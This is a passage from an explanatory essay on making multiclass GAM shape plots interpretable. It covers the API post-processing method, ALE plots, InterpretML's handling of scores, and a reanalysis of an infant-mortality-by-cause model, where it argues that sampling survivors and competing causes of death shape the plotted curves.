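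*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) plots avoid most of this problem. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, moves each case only from one edge of its own interval to the other, averages the changes in predicted probability, and adds up the averages along the range. The Python package described in scikit-explain's *Multiclass Classification* supports these plots for multiclass models. In the two-group example, an ALE plot of probability would correctly fall for the first class. However, a reader can recover a GAM's exact prediction for a patient by adding the patient's values from its shape functions, which is impossible with the averaged probabilities in an ALE plot.

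One compromise, which the paper does not discuss, is to apply ALE to log-probabilities and let the intervals shrink. This produces curves whose slopes are the $a_k$ derived above. The curves belong to the set of equivalent models, so they still add up to the exact predictions, and their slopes have the right average size as well as the right sign. For the logits $2x$, $x$ and $0$, the curves are the log-probabilities, and the middle one falls from −1.10 at $x = 0$ to −2.14 at $x = 2$ instead of staying flat. The curves are rougher than API's, with a roughness of 9.38 against 5.00 in the example with A, B and C, but this seems acceptable if readers care more about the size of an effect than about the smoothest plot.

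Even correct log-scale curves are hard to turn into risks. *Rethinking Log Odds* (Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a two-class model in which a one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the odds by five. That increase raises a 10% risk to 35.7% and a 25% risk to 62.5%. The paper proposes replacing the logistic function with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, so that each feature adds a fixed amount of probability. On credit risk data, this reduced accuracy only slightly. But unlike API, it changes the model's predictions, and the paper develops it only for two classes.

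### Whether current software applies API

InterpretML added multiclass EBMs in version 0.1.15, released on 26 August 2019, the same month as the KDD conference. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the experimental feature included "visualization and postprocessing". The notes do not mention API, but "postprocessing" probably refers to it, given the timing and the overlap between the two teams.

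The package currently seems to store scores without applying API to them. An example in the InterpretML documentation prints the scores of a three-class model for a numeric feature with three intervals. From the first interval to the second, the scores of the three classes change by 0.82, 18.93 and −19.33, and from the second to the third by 19.33, −18.85 and −0.63. After API, each set of changes would sum to zero if centring was enough, or include an exact zero if API had to correct a sign. These sets sum to 0.42 and −0.16, and neither includes a zero. The package could still apply API just before plotting the curves, but the developers do not say in the documentation or release notes whether it does. It is safer to assume that scores read directly from a multiclass EBM are raw.

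Two later additions to InterpretML relate to the same problem, but neither is API. In December 2023, the package gained experimental support for one-versus-rest models, the workaround that Zhang and colleagues used for mgcv. Each curve then follows its own two-class model's probability, at least until the rescaling. Version 0.6.2, from June 2024, added *purification* for multiclass models, according to Ecosyste.ms. Purification moves whatever a single-feature curve could express out of the interaction terms and into that curve. This removes the ambiguity between curves and interactions but does not change the common shift across classes.

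Mumuni and Mumuni describe API and both axioms in their survey, but they explain smoothness as the absence of discontinuities caused by noise. API can't remove noise because it adds the same function to every class's curve, so a spurious jump in one curve can only spread to the others. If one of three curves jumps by 3 and the other two are level, API produces jumps of 2, −1 and −1.

Zhang and colleagues suggested also using the method in tools such as LIME, which explain a black-box model by fitting a simple linear model around one prediction. With several classes, those linear models have the same ambiguity. They also wrote in 2019 that they were extending API to pairwise interactions. The release notes on Ecosyste.ms, which run to July 2025, mention no such extension, and it would probably be difficult, judging by the derivation above. If a model has a joint term for age and blood pressure,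 the effect of age on a logit depends on the patient's blood pressure. The average log-probability slope of each class then includes a contribution from the interaction, which differs between classes. That average slope no longer equals the slope of the age curve minus a common term, so the two rankings can differ, and there may be no shift that gives every age curve the right sign. An extension would have to apply the axiom to the curve and its interactions together, which means giving up the aim of reading each curve alone.

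## Infant deaths by cause: the test on real data

Zhang and colleagues tried API on a 12-class model that predicts whether a baby born in the United States will survive its first year and, if not, what it will die of. The data come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and cover 3,961,221 births in 2011, with 85 features. One class is survival, ten are the leading causes of infant death, and the last is all other causes. Over 99% of the babies survived.

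The number of births matches the National Center for Health Statistics' *2011 Cohort Linked Birth/Infant Death Data Set*. This file links the birth certificate of each baby born in 2011 to a death certificate if the baby died before its first birthday. It contains 23,568 linked deaths, about 0.6% of births. The file's guide lists the ten causes in the same order as the 2018 draft of the paper, but the fourth cause is sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) in the guide and sudden unexpected infant death (SUID) in the draft. SUID is normally a broader category that includes accidental suffocation in bed, which the guide counts under accidents. The paper's SUID class therefore probably contains only SIDS.

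### What the plots showed

Zhang and colleagues first drew the curves for birthweight and Apgar score in the base-class view, with survival fixed at zero. Minutes after birth, staff give a newborn an Apgar score from 0 to 10 for its heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. Almost every cause of death seemed to become more likely as birthweight or Apgar score fell. A medical expert objected that the risk hardly seemed to differ by cause.

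After API, the causes looked much less alike. Deaths related to prematurity rose at low birthweights, but SUID rose only slightly, and accidents fell for the smallest babies. Malformations peaked near 1.5 kg. On the Apgar plot, three causes peaked at scores of 3 to 4 instead of at the bottom of the scale.

API cannot have created these differences between causes, because it leaves the gaps between curves unchanged. If the curve for prematurity diverges from the curve for SUID at low weights in the redrawn plot, it also does so in the base-class view. API does change which curves slope up and which slope down, and this may make the differences easier to see. The layout may also help, because the draft's figure shows all the causes in one panel in the base-class view but groups the redrawn curves by shape in three panels.

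### Why SUID fell in the draft

The 2018 draft interprets the birthweight plot differently. In that reading, low-weight babies are *less* likely to die from SUID and accidents. Malformations, bacterial sepsis and neonatal haemorrhage peak at 1 to 2 kg, and circulatory diseases are roughly flat. The draft also covers gestation length. SUID, accidents and malformations become less likely in shorter pregnancies, while sepsis and several other causes peak at around 24 to 27 weeks.

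Sampling probably explains the change. The draft lists only 62,944 rows, which matches a sample of every linked death and 1% of the survivors (23,568 + 0.01 × 3,937,653 ≈ 62,944). Only 63% of the babies in such a sample survive. The draft's measure of class balance also matches. It is 0.564, the value obtained by applying the official split of deaths by cause to such a sample, whereas the full file would give about 0.02.

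The accuracy figures reported earlier must also come from the sample. A model with no features would have a loss of about 0.05 on the full file, but every method tested had a loss of about 0.8 or more.

An example with invented figures shows how dropping survivors can reverse a trend.

| | Normal weight, all births | Low weight, all births | Normal weight, 1% of survivors | Low weight, 1% of survivors |
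|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.135 |
| SUID | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| Other death | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.083 | 0.836 |

Among all births, the probability of SUID doubles at low weight, but in the sample it falls by almost two thirds. The sample leaves out most of the survivors, so it is largely a comparison among babies who died, and SUID accounts for half of the deaths at normal weight but only 3% at low weight.

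Sampling survivors doesn't change the shape of the curves in the base-class view. Keeping 1% of survivors multiplies the odds of every cause against survival by 100 at every birthweight, so each curve moves up by a constant. Sampling can change the shape of API's curves, because API's sign rule uses the average class probabilities. In this example, API's SUID curve is level when computed from all births but falls by 0.87 when computed from the sample. An analyst who needs to sample can avoid the problem by counting each sampled survivor 100 times when computing those averages.

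None of this proves that sampling caused the change. Zhang and colleagues may have altered other things between the two versions.

### What API does when almost everyone survives

Using all the births causes the same problem as with classes A, B and C, where API flattened a real trend because one class dominated. Suppose the probability of survival is 0.99, and the curves have slopes of 0 for survival and −3, −1 and −0.5 for three causes of death, so every cause becomes rarer as birthweight rises. These slopes, which use survival as the base class, are within 0.03 of the true ones. API adds 0.5 to each, giving 0.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 0. The last cause now looks unrelated to birthweight, though its probability falls by almost 40% per unit.

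In such cases, API adjusts all the curves together until the one with the weakest trend is flat, however strong that trend was. A nearly level SUID curve may therefore mean only that SUID depends on birthweight less than the other causes do.

### The curves against official death rates

The National Center for Health Statistics' *User Guide to the 2011 Period Linked Birth/Infant Death Public Use File* gives death rates by cause for babies under 2,500 g, the usual definition of low birthweight, and for heavier babies. It covers deaths that occurred in 2011, so its counts differ slightly from those for babies born in 2011. SIDS was 2.6 times as common among the low-weight babies as among the heavier ones, and fatal accidents were 2.8 times as common.

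The table below shows the result of applying the API formula to all 12 classes, with these two weight groups as the only feature. This calculation is not in the paper. The last three columns show how much each curve changes from normal to low weight, and a positive number means the curve rises for lighter babies.

| Outcome | Per 100,000 births, under 2,500 g | Per 100,000 births, 2,500 g or more | Actual change in log-probability | API, all births | API, 1% of survivors |
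|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gestation and low birthweight | 1,252.8 | 0.9 | +7.23 | +6.27 | +4.59 |
| Bacterial sepsis | 148.9 | 1.5 | +4.61 | +3.64 | +1.97 |
| Malformations | 956.5 | 53.4 | +2.89 | +1.92 | +0.25 |
| Circulatory diseases | 86.0 | 6.2 | +2.63 | +1.67 | 0 |
| Accidents | 71.7 | 25.8 | +1.02 | +0.06 | −1.61 |
| SIDS | 111.5 | 42.6 | +0.96 | 0 | −1.67 |
| Survival | 94,918 | 99,792 | −0.05 | −1.01 | −2.68 |

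In the last column, SIDS and accidents fall, circulatory diseases are flat, and deaths from prematurity rise, which closely resembles the draft. With all births, SIDS is level and accidents rise very slightly, which is close to the published reading of SUID. The base-class view would be off by only 0.05 in every row, because the log-probability of survival changes by that amount.

This strongly supports the sampling explanation, but the comparison with the paper is rough. The model's birthweight curve compares babies with the same gestation, Apgar score and other features, whereas the official rates compare light babies with heavy ones without adjusting for those features. Some of the 2.6-fold difference in SIDS could therefore appear in the model's gestation curve instead.

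Later data on SUID in the broad sense show the same trend. In *Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Sudden Unexpected Infant Death*, Ekome, Oladimeji and colleagues (2026) counted 61,594 such deaths among 66 million US births from 2007 to 2023. The rate rises steadily as birthweight falls, from 0.48 per 1,000 births at 4,000 g or more to 2.95 below 1,500 g. It is also higher in premature babies, at 3.08 per 1,000 for those born at 28 to 31 weeks, compared with 0.81 for those born at 37 to 41 weeks. The draft's reading of SUID is therefore wrong as a description of American babies, for both birthweight and gestation. The published version gets the direction right for birthweight, but readers who take "only slightly" as the size of the effect will probably underestimate it.

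*Injury related infant death* (2001) examined 10.7 million US births from 1989 to 1991. It reports that very low birthweight babies had 2.9 times the odds of dying from an unintentional injury, after adjustment for the mother's age, education, smoking and other social factors. This seems to contradict the published curve for accidents, which falls for the smallest babies, but both could be right because very few of those babies live long enough to have an accident.

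### Competing causes of death

Each baby in the data has one outcome, so a baby who dies of prematurity on its first day is no longer at risk of SIDS. Statisticians call such causes *competing causes*. In the 2011 birth cohort, 95% of deaths attributed to short gestation and low birthweight came in the first week, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. About 90% of SIDS deaths and 89% of fatal accidents came after the first four weeks.

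Among babies born under 500 g, 846 in 1,000 died within the year. If the 154 in 1,000 who survived had three times the usual risk of a fatal accident, fatal accidents per birth would still be only 0.154 × 3 = 0.46 of the usual rate. At 500 to 749 g, where 590 in 1,000 survived, the same assumption gives 1.77 times the usual rate. A true fall in fatal accidents per birth is therefore plausible for the very lightest babies, about one birth in 600, but less so for low-weight babies in general. The official tables do not break accidents down finely enough to settle the question.

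The peaks may have the same origin. If malformations become a less common cause of death below 1.5 kg, this could be because prematurity kills many of those babies first, even though a malformation could be just as dangerous to them. The peaks at Apgar scores of 3 to 4 could also occur because babies with lower scores die of something else. A doctor sending home a baby who weighed 700 g at birth needs to know the risk of SIDS for a baby who has already survived intensive care. The model gives the probability of a SIDS death as estimated at birth, which can move in the opposite direction.

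The curves also don't show what would happen if a baby's weight were changed. A malformation can slow growth before birth, in which case the low weight is a result of the condition that kills the baby. A low Apgar score is a sign that a baby is in trouble, so changing the score itself would not prevent a death. The model also holds the Apgar score fixed when it estimates the effect of birthweight, so the estimate leaves out any harm that low weight does by making the baby weaker at birth.

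Even the general claim that low birthweight causes infant deaths is in dispute. Gage, Fang and colleagues (*Racial disparities in infant mortality*, 2010) tested the hypothesis that birthweight is not on the causal path to death for "normal" births, those in the central part of the weight distribution. For these births, they attributed the mortality difference between African American and European American infants to an effect independent of birthweight.

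### Do the redrawn plots help readers?

The evidence that they do consists of comments from medical experts, who found the base-class plots misleading. The draft also reports that experts confirmed the finding that birthweight has little effect on circulatory diseases. But the official death rate from circulatory diseases is 14 times as high in low-weight babies. The flat curve might still be right for babies of equal gestation, but the contrast shows how easily an expert can agree with a plot because it looks plausible. Neither version of the paper reports a controlled test comparing readers who see one kind of plot with readers who see the other.

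Zhang and colleagues cite a 2010 perception study, *Graphical Perception of Multiple Time Series* by Javed, McDonnel and Elmqvist, to support their aim of making each curve readable alone. The study gives a reason to spare readers from comparing 12 curves at once, but it doesn't show that people read API's curves correctly. It was also about charts of data over time, which don't have the complications of softmax.

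A later experiment did use GAM plots. For *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 real datasets and selected 144 of the 1,120 resulting plots. They removed the labels that gave context and asked 57 people to rate the mental effort each plot took on a scale from 1 to 9. All 57 had first answered every question correctly in a short test on reading line graphs, which 26 other recruits failed. The number of *kinks* (peaks and troughs) explained 86.4% of the variation in the plots' average ratings.

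This gives some support to the idea behind the axiom of smoothness, since spurious wiggles make a curve more tiring to read. But API minimises quadratic variation, which need not reduce the number of kinks. A shallow ripple with many kinks can have a lower quadratic variation than a steep straight line with no kinks.

Kruschel and colleagues also measured only effort, and a plot can be easy to read but still mislead. For example, API's line for SIDS in the table above is level, with no kinks, even though the risk is 2.6 times as high for small babies. A direct test of understanding would be to show people the same model in both views, with the same number of panels, and count how often they correctly judge whether a given cause becomes more or less likely.
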